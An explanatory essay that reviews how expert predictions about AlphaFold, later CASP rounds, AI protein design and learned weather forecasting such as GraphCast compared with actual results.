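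David Baker's group came second, a long way behind. CASP ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores over all targets. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's model beats the average model of the same target. The table gives this sum, the errors that Jumper and colleagues reported in their main paper, and the template modelling scores in *Protein Structure Prediction*, a later review.

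| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Total z-score | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Template modelling score, 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Template modelling score, 23 hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The errors in ångströms exclude the worst-fitting 5% of residues. Even so, a typical backbone error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found that other groups had a higher GDT than AlphaFold on only four targets.

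Human help does not explain the result. DeepMind's researchers intervened substantially on three targets, which raised the average score by about one point. By the end of the round, they had improved the automatic system enough that the same interventions would have made almost no difference. One problem they fixed was that predictions for very long chains collapsed. They had trained the network on stretches of 256 residues. After they trained it further on stretches of 384, it worked on a protein of 2,180 residues.

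Some of the low scores turned out to be poor measures of the program's accuracy. Two of the three worst were for proteins that laboratories had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, which works on molecules in solution. Researchers rechecked the raw data for one of them and found that DeepMind's model fitted it better than the published structure did. Their corrected structure matched the model with a GDT of 89. The other protein moves between several shapes, and DeepMind may have predicted one of the rarer ones.

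The third was a real failure, with a GDT of about 50. Dozens of interlocking copies of this protein form part of a bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that the cell uses to swim. AlphaFold 2 placed a long sheet at the wrong angle. The organisers pointed out that entrants had no information about how the copies fit together, which explains much of the error. But the prediction was still wrong for a biologist who wants to know the protein's shape in the cell.

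AlphaFold's predictions for LmrP showed another limit. This transport protein switches between a shape that opens inwards and one that opens outwards. DeepMind chose the inward shape first, but the laboratory had measured the outward one, with another molecule in the pore. The third of DeepMind's five models matched the measured shape best.

Crystallographers also questioned what it means to match an experiment. *DeepMind and CASP14*, an article from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), noted that cooling a crystal to very low temperatures changes details of the protein's structure and motion. A model that scores above 90 may therefore still miss some details of the protein at body temperature.

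### Structures that laboratories could not solve

In August 2020 the assessors met online to discuss the models from group 427, an anonymous entrant that turned out to be DeepMind. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". His colleagues had a protein that could settle the question, as they describe in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. They had X-ray data for a receptor from a heat-loving microbe but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have leaked it to DeepMind.

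The obstacle was the phase problem that Carbone described. A crystallographer cannot calculate a structure without the phases of the scattered X-rays. In molecular replacement, the crystallographer takes the phases from a similar structure and improves them step by step against the measured intensities. This works only if the starting structure is close enough. Group 427's models had a GDT of around 80 and were good enough to solve the receptor. The next best groups scored around 55, and their models had too many local errors.

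CASP's organisers reported that models from the 2020 round helped to solve three difficult crystal structures and one structure from electron microscopy. A model also revealed a mistake in another laboratory's structure. To correct it, the researchers had to know which of two prolines, a kind of amino acid, had a shape found in only about one proline in 15.

Later tests showed that these cases weren't flukes. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a study of 215 structures that laboratories had solved by measuring the phases in extra experiments, probably because molecular replacement had failed. Molecular replacement worked for 208 of them when it started from AlphaFold models. Unlike the CASP scores, these results don't depend on a chosen threshold.

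### What people said afterwards

In DeepMind's announcement, Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in structural biology and then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* says "no one" was prepared for it. Both statements were made after the result, and neither names anyone who had predicted slower progress.

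Documents from before the result suggest that it was less surprising than Ramakrishnan's remark implies. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected that predicting the overall shape would take about four more years if progress continued, and in the same essay he wrote that something like a solution was conceivable within about five. His threshold was a mean score of about 85. In 2020 the trend line for the best models reached about 85 even for the most difficult targets, so it took two years instead of four. Many biologists outside structure prediction may have expected to wait decades, but Ramakrishnan's remark alone isn't enough to show that.

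AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, declined to take credit for a good forecast. He wrote that he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, and might even have said that they would require physical simulation. This account is believable and counts against his own foresight, but it relies on memory, since he admitted that he had never written the date down. He also recalled his written forecast a little imprecisely, describing it in 2020 as a median between 70 and 90 by 2022, while the 2018 essay had said a mean of about 85.

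He also noted that the second-placed group in 2020 had reached about the level he remembered expecting for 2022. Extrapolating the trend had failed only for DeepMind, which had redesigned its method. The rest of the field had kept roughly to the trend or run somewhat ahead of it. By 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers performed about as well as the best entrants of 2018.

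### The dispute over "solved"

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told the 2020 conference that predicting the structure of single protein chains was a solved problem. The organisers later limited this claim to proteins with an ordered structure. AlQuraishi agreed that the problem was solved, but made further exceptions, such as proteins whose shape depends on a metal atom. By "solved" he meant that scientists now knew a solution was possible and how to reach it, and that the remaining work was engineering, even if some of it proved harder than the original problem.

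Kryshtafovych and colleagues recorded two objections in their review of the 2020 round. One is that a folding protein has no access to the sequences of its relatives, while AlphaFold 2 starts by looking them up. The organisers replied that, on the hardest targets of 2020, accuracy no longer fell when fewer relatives were known. This is only partly convincing, because DeepMind tested a much larger set of proteins and found that accuracy dropped substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences. Some predictions from a single sequence were still very accurate.

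Jumper and colleagues suggested that the network needs related sequences to find roughly the right structure but not to refine it. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* later reported an experiment that fits this idea. AlphaFold was given candidate structures without any information from related sequences, and its confidence scores identified good candidates better than any of the specialised programs in the 2020 round. The network had apparently learned something general about what a correct protein structure looks like, beyond how to read coevolution.

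The other objection is that a solution to the folding problem must explain how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure. The intermediate structures inside its network are steps in a calculation, and nobody has reason to think that a real protein passes through them. The organisers answered that proteins do not need a special pathway, because their energy falls progressively as they fold. They also pointed to the many artificial proteins that fold well although their designers planned no pathway. This is a good argument that structures can be predicted without knowing the pathway, but it does not show what the pathway is.

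The organisers thought this objection reflected a more general unease that nobody knows what the network is doing. Some of its successes are odd from a physicist's point of view. For example, it correctly arranged the parts of a protein that hold a zinc atom, although the calculation contained no zinc. A physical simulation without the zinc would lack the forces that hold those parts in place. The network was predicting what biologists usually find when they measure such a protein, which can be enough to get the structure right without modelling the forces.

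The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to call the problem. Since 1994, CASP had tested only whether a predicted model matched the measured structure, not whether it explained folding, and DeepMind's models matched for most single chains. AlQuraishi, who accepted the word "solved" for structure prediction, wrote that understanding the folding process might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

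### Which limit claims fell

CASP's organisers introduced the refinement category in 2008 because they thought that learning from known structures could get only so close, and that atomic accuracy would require physics and some simulation of the atoms' movements. In 2021, after AlphaFold 2's results, they wrote that this assumption seemed to be incorrect. AlphaFold 2 does finish with a short physical adjustment, but this only corrects impossible bonds and clashes between atoms and does not improve the measured accuracy. No entrant in the refinement contest improved any model to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly.

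Unger and Moult's advice to mimic the folding pathway, already doubtful by 2016, also proved mistaken. The 2021 review, which Moult co-wrote, calls the old argument for a specific pathway fallacious.

AlphaFold 2 did not refute the hardness proofs or Levinthal's point about exhaustive search. In 2019 the organisers remarked that X-ray accuracy was still a long way off. This was true of the models they had just assessed but, if read as a forecast, was wrong within about a year.

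AlQuraishi's forecast that mutated and designed proteins would take perhaps 20 years could not yet be judged at the end of 2020, because CASP had not tested how well AlphaFold captures the effect of a small change in sequence. He wrote that a month before the results he would have predicted that it did not do this very well, but that he was no longer sure.

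## Which limits did experts name after AlphaFold, and which still hold?

In 2018, AlQuraishi guessed that the problems of mutated and designed proteins might take 20 years to solve. The two problems have turned out to be very different. Engineers now routinely check designed proteins with AlphaFold and its successors, but the effect of changing a single amino acid is still hard to predict.

The best record of the limits experts named after AlphaFold comes from CASP's organisers and assessors, who describe after each round what the entrants' methods could not do. They express doubts about current methods but don't predict when those limits will be overcome. In 2022 the organisers added trial contests for RNA, small molecules and proteins with several shapes. CASP (2026) chose the 2026 categories to cover areas where deep learning "has yet to deliver", and published the list before the contest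 began.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2024 round, in which 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 models for 101 targets. The 2026 round ended with a conference in Rome. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, gives one successful team's rankings but no accuracy scores, so most of the detailed figures here are from 2024.

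### Single proteins and their relatives

Predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve. The best models improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, although DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in that second period. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think models of most proteins already agree with experiment as closely as errors in the measured structures allow. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise saw barely any room for improvement in the backbone. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, entrants found the correct overall fold for every target. Large proteins remain harder. Of 21 units whose best model scored below 90, 18 came from targets with at least 500 residues.

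It is less clear whether the limit on proteins with few known relatives still holds. In DeepMind's 2021 tests, AlphaFold 2 became much less accurate when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences. In the 2024 round, the number of relatives made only a minor difference, but very few targets came from small families, so a sharp drop in accuracy among them could easily have gone undetected. There is a hint of improvement in a comparison of two public servers, where AlphaFold 2 scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold 3 on seven targets, three of them viral proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that the newer program may depend less on a good alignment of related sequences. The organisers still listed proteins with weak evolutionary information as a critical weakness for 2026.

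General-purpose AI depends on the databases even more. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked 12 coding agents to predict the 2024 targets without using other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, reached an average GDT of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases it reached 24.1, not far above the score of about 20 that a largely random prediction gets. On targets for which the search found no template, the agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3.

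### Protein complexes

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 failed on interlocking flagellum proteins. These proteins form a complex, which is two or more molecules bound together, and DeepMind had not trained the program to predict complexes.

Within days of AlphaFold 2's release in 2021, however, users found that they could join two protein sequences with a long gap or a flexible linker and get a plausible model of the pair. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, an August 2026 essay by couteiral, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper, explains that residues that touch across the boundary between two proteins also tend to change together, and that the network had learned to use that signal. DeepMind soon released a version for complexes, AlphaFold-Multimer.

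CASP measures success by the contacts between the chains. If P is the share of predicted contacts that are correct and R the share of true contacts that the model includes, the score is

F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A model that predicts 50 contacts, 40 of them correct, for an interface with 60 true contacts scores about 0.73. The best scores rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, when entrants began to use AlphaFold-based methods. In 2024 the median score of the best models for 40 complexes was around 0.8, though easier targets may explain part of the rise since 2022.

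Even so, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls the problem "an unsolved challenge". More than 30% of the targets were very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many of the very hard targets were complexes of an antibody and its antigen, the molecule it binds. The immune system makes antibodies by shuffling gene segments and mutating them within one body, so an antibody and its antigen have no shared evolutionary history from which a program could infer where they touch.

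Some groups have partly overcome this limit. In 2024 the most successful group used a physics-based program to generate many possible arrangements of the two molecules, then refined them with several versions of AlphaFold. Its scores were still poor for three of the eight immune targets. Generating more candidates is not enough by itself. When the organisers gave every group about 8,040 ready-made models per target, accuracy generally did not improve.

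The organisers called immune complexes "a major failure area" before the 2026 round. 毛 and 杨 report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in this category. Its program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their models. The ranking does not show how many complexes the team got right, so it is not enough to determine whether the limit still holds.

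### Small molecules

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. In 2018, AlQuraishi saw no clear progress towards the accuracy drug designers need in these pockets, about 1 ångström. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 partly to meet this need. It handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and it builds a structure by starting from random atom positions and removing the randomness step by step. The companies at first withheld the code and later released it with tight restrictions. Other groups, including the teams behind Boltz, Chai, Protenix and OpenFold, rebuilt the model within a year, and couteiral estimates that their versions are about 90% of the way to the original.

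For the 2024 round two drug companies supplied unpublished data on 228 complexes of proteins with small molecules. The assessors measured the typical distance between predicted and true atom positions,

RMSD = √( (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² )

where N is the number of atoms in the small molecule, xᵢ the predicted position of atom i and yᵢ the measured one. AlphaFold 3, which the assessors ran as a control, beat every entrant. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, but many bad misses raised the average to nearly 2. Computational chemists usually count anything below 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would be satisfied with that, and by their stricter limit of 1 ångström about half of the models were good enough.

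These were also fairly easy cases, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the public database already held structures of them with similar molecules. A separate benchmark study that the organisers cite found that accuracy falls sharply for new kinds of complex.

Predicting how strongly a molecule binds went much worse. The assessors used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of molecules:

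τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The predictions reached only 0.42, meaning they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then provided the measured structures and asked for new predictions, but the results did not improve, so errors in the predicted positions were not the main obstacle.

Models like AlphaFold 3 are likely to struggle with drugs because a drug has no evolutionary relatives and tiny changes to it can matter a great deal. couteiral gives the example of doramapimod, a failed anti-inflammatory drug whose potency changes 250-fold with a single methyl group (one carbon atom and its hydrogens). A chemist can explain the difference by looking at the structure, and physics-based calculations can estimate it, but these models don't even predict how the molecule's position changes.

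Researchers exposed this weakness with a deliberately unfair test on CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They replaced every residue in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed the side chains that hold the ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all placed the ATP exactly where it had been. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine instead, the models still placed the ATP inside, overlapping with other atoms. Boltz-2, a newer model that also estimates binding strength, can steer its structures towards ones that a conventional force field allows. According to couteiral, this reduces the overlaps but doesn't stop the model from putting a molecule in an all-glycine pocket.

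### Single mutations

Mutating one residue barely alters the alignment of related sequences that AlphaFold uses, so the network tends to predict the family's usual structure. This prediction is often correct because most mutations leave the fold intact, but it is a poor guide when a mutation disrupts the fold.

In CASP's 2022 round, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would cause two copies of a protein to exchange parts, an arrangement nobody had seen before in that protein. But this was one case, and none of CASP's categories for 2026 is about mutations.

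Predicting whether a mutation causes disease is a different task. Evolutionary data are very useful for it, because if a position hardly ever varies among related proteins, a change there is probably harmful. In *AlphaFold*, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) list AlphaMissense, a model for this task, among DeepMind's successors to AlphaFold. AlphaMissense can classify a mutation correctly without predicting how the protein's shape changes, so its results do not resolve AlQuraishi's doubt. His 20 years run until 2038, and he may still be right about mutated proteins.

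### Proteins with several shapes or none

CASP's organisers had not counted proteins without an ordered structure as solved. Many proteins switch between shapes, and some have long stretches that never settle into one. A complete answer for such a protein is a list of shapes and how often the protein adopts each of them. For two shapes A and B with free energies E_A and E_B, physics gives the ratio

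p_A / p_B = e^(−(E_A − E_B)/kT)

An error of only 2.3 kT in the energy difference changes this ratio tenfold. The training data help little because laboratories usually publish one structure at a time, often from a frozen sample.

The 2024 round included 10 targets that each take several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, all with help from partial templates. Entrants predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy in only one case, a porin. This barrel-shaped protein bends some of its strands inwards to grip another molecule, and the database already contained distant relatives in that state.

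In another test, groups predicted the shapes taken by a flexible linker of just six residues that joins two parts of a bacterial protein. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes, each with a frequency. The assessors compared the submissions with laboratory data from X-ray scattering and magnetic resonance. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best fitted the X-ray data did not rank highly on the magnetic resonance data. The organisers caution that measurement errors may explain part of the mismatch.

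Microsoft's BioEmu is one of several models that learn the distribution of shapes from physical simulations of moving proteins, so it inherits those simulations' approximations. couteiral sees no real progress on the problem and blames a shortage of good reference data as much as the methods. That seems fair, since CASP's organisers tried to find a larger set of targets for 2024 and only partly succeeded.

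### RNA

RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, also folds into structures that matter for its function. Hopes were high that the methods that had worked for proteins would also work for RNA. After the trial contest of 2022, the assessors concluded that deep learning was not yet effective at predicting RNA structures, though they had few targets to judge by.

In 2024 they had 42 and reached the same conclusion. Without a related structure to copy, almost all models were poor, and the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones. The programs usually predicted the standard base pairs, familiar from the DNA double helix, but mostly missed the unusual pairs that help give an RNA its overall shape. For one target, the closest model contained none of the six unusual pairs in the real structure and added one that does not exist.

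Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of examples is the most likely reason. Laboratories released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024, and each is expensive to determine. The most successful group combined a traditional method with AlphaFold 3. In its plans for 2026, CASP wrote that traditional and deep learning methods both still failed badly without a related structure, despite some people's claims that deep learning had solved the problem. It added that new methods were appearing quickly, so this limit is among the most likely to need revision once the assessors publish their full analysis of the 2026 round.

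### Designing binders and antibodies

Engineers usually design a protein in three steps. One program, often RFdiffusion, proposes a backbone. Another, ProteinMPNN, finds an amino acid sequence that should fold into it. AlphaFold then predicts the structure of that sequence, and the engineers discard the design if the prediction differs from the proposed backbone. According to couteiral, this last check raised success rates roughly tenfold within months.

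Designed proteins have no evolutionary history, but engineers choose regular, very stable shapes with few plausible alternatives, so there is much less to search through. AlphaFold also turned out to be good at judging whether a sequence suits a given shape. AlQuraishi's 20-year estimate was off by about 15 years for these proteins.

Antibodies took a little longer. Absci, an American biotechnology company, reported the first antibody designs from a generative model in 2023, and couteiral calls the result a flop. About two years later, four companies reported that between several per cent and somewhat over 10% of their new antibodies bound the intended target. AlphaFold 3 again helped choose the candidates. In one study its confidence score ranked a working antibody above a failed one 86% of the time. This success is surprising given AlphaFold 3's poor record on natural immune complexes,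 but a designer keeps most of the antibody fixed, varies only a few loops, and can discard any design that looks doubtful.

A blinded competition, AIntibody, has since compared AI-designed antibodies. Aureka (2026), the company that won, announced that its design had surpassed the best experimental result. The blinding gives the result some credibility, but the winner's press release is not a neutral source.

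Other laboratory campaigns have reported much higher hit rates. The Latent Labs Team's *Latent-X* (2025) reports hit rates above 90% for small ring-shaped peptides on every benchmark target, with 30 to 100 designs tested per target. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes a test of more than a million candidates against 133 targets, with hit rates of up to 63.5%. One cannot rank the programs by these figures, because targets differ greatly in difficulty, laboratories set different thresholds for binding, and the 63.5% is a best case.

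In 2026, general-purpose models were also used to design proteins. In August, Anthropic reported that two versions of Claude had designed small proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). On 24 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding for five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code, then specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound. This hit rate is for the combination of models, and GPT-6.2 alone might have done worse.

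凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the result with the 19% that RFdiffusion's makers reported in their original paper. For a laboratory, the difference matters less than it seems. If each design has a probability p of binding, the chance of at least one success among n designs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But that rate is an average, and results varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits for the immune signalling protein IL-17A and only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly, TrkA's rate was about 1.6%, and a laboratory would need to test nearly 150 designs for the same chance.

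In another experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 bound, as did 179 of 272 altered fragments of five antibody drugs. In tests run only on computers, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time at building proteins around a required structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 placed small molecules correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. OpenAI warns that the models may have remembered some of the benchmark answers, and that they are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence.

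Besides binding its target, a drug must be specific, stable, active and safe. Enzymes are harder still, because they must speed up a chemical reaction as well as bind a molecule. None of these binding tests shows that a program can design a good enzyme.

### Has evolutionary data run out?

couteiral argues that progress since AlphaFold 2 has been slow because the whole field depends on coevolution. The argument fits the pattern of failures well. Single proteins have the strongest evolutionary signal and the best predictions. Ordinary complexes come next. Antibodies bound to their targets and small molecules have almost no such signal, and the programs do poorly on them. The essay also rejects two rival explanations. Computing power can't be the obstacle, since training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices, and companies with billions of dollars could surely have bought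 more data if data were the problem.

Part of the apparent slowdown arose simply because the measurements leave little room for scores on single proteins to improve, which no new idea would change. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, a Scientific American article from August 2026, Randolph likewise describes AlphaFold as having largely accomplished the task it was built for. Progress also continued after 2021. Predictions of protein complexes improved enormously in 2022, and the apparent plateau came in the 2024 round.

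RNA also fits the argument poorly. RNA molecules have evolutionary relatives, and paired bases often change together, so the programs have a signal to use. They still fail, which is more consistent with the organisers' view that the programs were trained on too few structures. More funding would not quickly fix this, because someone has to make each molecule and measure it.

The essay itself notes that structure prediction works for designed proteins and antibodies without coevolution, which is evidence against a general dependence on evolutionary data. Its explanation is that prediction involves both finding candidate structures and judging them. Coevolution helps with finding them, and AlphaFold seems to have learned something more general about judging them. This would also explain why the physics-based program did well on immune complexes in 2024: it supplied candidates that AlphaFold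 could not find by itself. If so, AlphaFold does depend on evolutionary data, but less broadly than the essay's title suggests.

A British project called OpenBind may help decide between the explanations. It aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules, and how strongly they bind, over five years. If existing kinds of model improve greatly when trained on these data, the shortage of examples was the main obstacle. If they still put ATP into a pocket that cannot hold it, they need more physics.

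| Limit claim | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed proteins may take 20 years | 2018 | Overturned for the stable shapes engineers choose |
| Mutated proteins may take 20 years | 2018 | Standing |
| No clear progress towards 1 Å accuracy in drug pockets | 2018 | Narrowed: AlphaFold 3 reaches it in about half of cases on well-studied targets |
| Accuracy drops below about 30 related sequences | 2021 | Standing, with few new tests |
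| Only proteins with an ordered structure count as solved | 2021 | Standing |
| Deep learning is not yet effective for RNA | 2022 round | Standing on the 2024 results |
| Predicting complexes is unsolved | 2024 round | Narrowed, mainly to immune complexes |
| Predictions of binding strength are very unsuccessful | 2024 round | Standing |

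## How did meteorologists' doubts about learned weather forecasts fare?

Meteorologists published several predictions about machine learning, with reasons, whereas structural biologists had put few in writing before AlphaFold. Some of the meteorologists had tried to build a learned forecast themselves. Much of this record comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose global forecasts are the usual benchmark.

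### Forecasting from equations

Numerical weather prediction means solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, divide the work into stages, beginning with an estimate of what the weather is now. Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites deliver millions of measurements a day, but these still leave large gaps. Forecasters fill them by data assimilation, which combines the measurements with the previous forecast. For a single temperature x, the computer minimises

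J(x) = (x − b)² / σ_b² + (x − y)² / σ_y²

where b is the previous forecast, y the measurement, and σ_b and σ_y their typical errors. If the forecast was 20 °C with an error of 2 degrees and a thermometer reads 17 °C with an error of 1 degree, the best estimate is 17.6 °C. A weather centre does this for a whole atmosphere at once.

The computer then moves the estimated state x forward in short steps:

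x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt × F(x(t))

Here F comes from the laws for momentum, mass and energy. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than the grid boxes, so modellers represent them with approximate, hand-tuned formulas. Statistical corrections then turn the output into forecasts for users.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow. ECMWF therefore also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and uses their spread to estimate probabilities.

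Decades of work had made physical weather models hard to beat. Schultz and colleagues reported that ECMWF's temperature forecasts three days ahead had a typical error of about 2 degrees, and that physical models could predict a hurricane's position to within 150 km up to four days ahead.

### Doubts from people who had tried

Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF built a small learned forecast, described in *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models* (2018). It represented the atmosphere by one quantity, the pressure pattern several kilometres up, at 1,860 points around the globe. They trained neural networks on 67,200 hourly snapshots to predict the change over the next hour, then applied the networks repeatedly to forecast further ahead.

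The better version calculated the change at each point from the values in its neighbourhood. For five days it was more accurate than assuming the weather would not change, and at first it also beat a physical model with a very coarse grid. It was much less accurate than ECMWF's real forecast. Some versions developed chequerboard patterns near the poles, and none stayed stable for more than about two weeks.

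Dueben and Bauer argued that a network connecting every point on Earth to every other would need far too many adjustable settings at high resolution. But if the network used only nearby points to forecast each location, it would have to take short time steps, because weather from farther away could affect that location over a longer step. Their results became much worse when they tried steps longer than an hour, and they expected the step to shrink in proportion to the grid spacing.

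They also worried that, with only a few decades of satellite records and a changing climate, a network might meet conditions absent from its training data, such as an Arctic without summer ice. Nothing forced a network to conserve mass or energy, either. They concluded that "it will be difficult for these models to compete with conventional models" in the medium range (up to about ten days ahead) and beyond. They gave no date for this claim, and it covers only networks that predict the atmosphere on a grid, one time step at a time. In the same paper, they wrote that physical forecast models might become obsolete.

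In his 2020 lecture slides, *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, Dueben asked whether replacing the whole model with neural networks was the future and answered "Unlikely". He cited instability, problems conserving physical quantities, the difficulty of adding more variables, and a data record of only about 40 years. On another slide, he wrote that the outcome over the next ten years could range from no lasting effect to full replacement, and he described the uncertainty as still very large.

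In February 2021, Schultz and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany asked whether one learned system could turn raw observations into finished forecasts, with no data assimilation or physical model. They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first.

Rare extremes were one of the meteorologists' main concerns, because a decade of data for any given place in Germany would contain fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain (more than 25 mm in an hour). They also thought that a learned system would probably need some built-in physics to succeed, and that much work remained before it could estimate its own uncertainty as well as an ensemble does. Their conclusion left the question in their paper's title open.

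They were not hostile to the technology, and complained that some sceptics had dismissed all neural networks after testing only very simple ones. They had also found studies that were too optimistic because the training and test data came from overlapping periods.

In January 2021 ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap, *Machine learning at ECMWF*, with Dueben as first author. It set 13 milestones, mostly for training courses, hardware, software and data. None were scientific, partly because "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs". ECMWF planned to fully integrate machine learning into numerical weather prediction by 2031, improving many parts of it. One row in a long table of projects covered forecasting the weather entirely with a neural network, and the next step listed was to explore irregular grids with a Swiss university.

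In *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (2023), Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF recalled that they had considered learned forecasts interesting research but unlikely to reach operational use, and so "not a wise investment of ECMWF resources". They wrote this in hindsight, but Dueben's slides and the roadmap support it. *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction*, a 2023 review, similarly recalled that experts had commonly thought the medium range too challenging and the numerical models too strong. The slides and roadmap support that account too.

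Other researchers were more hopeful. *WeatherBench* (2020), which Dueben co-wrote, gave machine-learning groups a common dataset and set of scores, and suggested that learned models might do better where physical models struggle. An April 2022 seminar by Durran, Weyn and colleagues was titled *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*.

### How GraphCast works

Google DeepMind developed GraphCast in late 2022. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues described it the following year in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, published in *Science*. They trained it on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A reanalysis is a complete, consistent estimate of past weather that a weather centre makes by applying data assimilation to decades of old observations.

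GraphCast divides the globe into about a million points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers: five surface quantities, such as temperature and wind near the ground, and six more at each of 37 heights. One state of the weather is therefore a list of about 236 million numbers. GraphCast takes two such states, the present one and the one from six hours earlier, and calculates the change over the next six hours:

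x(t + 6h) = x(t) + f_θ( x(t), x(t − 6h) )

This has the same form as a step in a physical model, but a neural network f_θ with 36.7 million parameters replaces the equations. The program then treats its prediction as the present state and repeats the calculation, taking forty steps to make a ten-day forecast.

In each step, GraphCast first transfers the data to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the sphere. The designers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and divided each triangle into four, six times over. They kept the connections from every stage, so some link close neighbours and others span a large part of the globe. In each of 16 rounds, every mesh point updates its values using those of the points connected to it. GraphCast then transfers the results back to the original grid.

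GraphCast's design avoids Dueben and Bauer's dilemma. Its long connections carry influences across the globe in a few rounds without linking every point to every other. GraphCast's grid is 24 times finer than theirs, so by their rule it would need steps of about two and a half minutes, but it uses six-hour steps. Its mesh is also evenly spaced, so points don't crowd together at the poles, where Dueben and Bauer's networks had become unstable.

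Training minimised the squared difference between GraphCast's forecasts and ERA5. The team first scored one step at a time, then gradually extended this to 12 steps, or three days, so that the network learned to cope with its own earlier errors. The training objective contained no penalty for breaking a conservation law. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised processors, and the trained model produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one.

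### The test against ECMWF's best forecast

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on weather from 2018, a year outside the training data. They scored 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 times up to ten days ahead, or 1,380 targets in all. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them. For the pressure pattern that Dueben and Bauer had tried to predict, its error was about 7 to 14% smaller than HRES's.

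HRES beat GraphCast mostly in the stratosphere, which GraphCast's training objective gave little weight. With the two highest levels excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. The comparison left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases, so it doesn't show how well GraphCast forecasts the heavy rain that Schultz and colleagues had used as their example.

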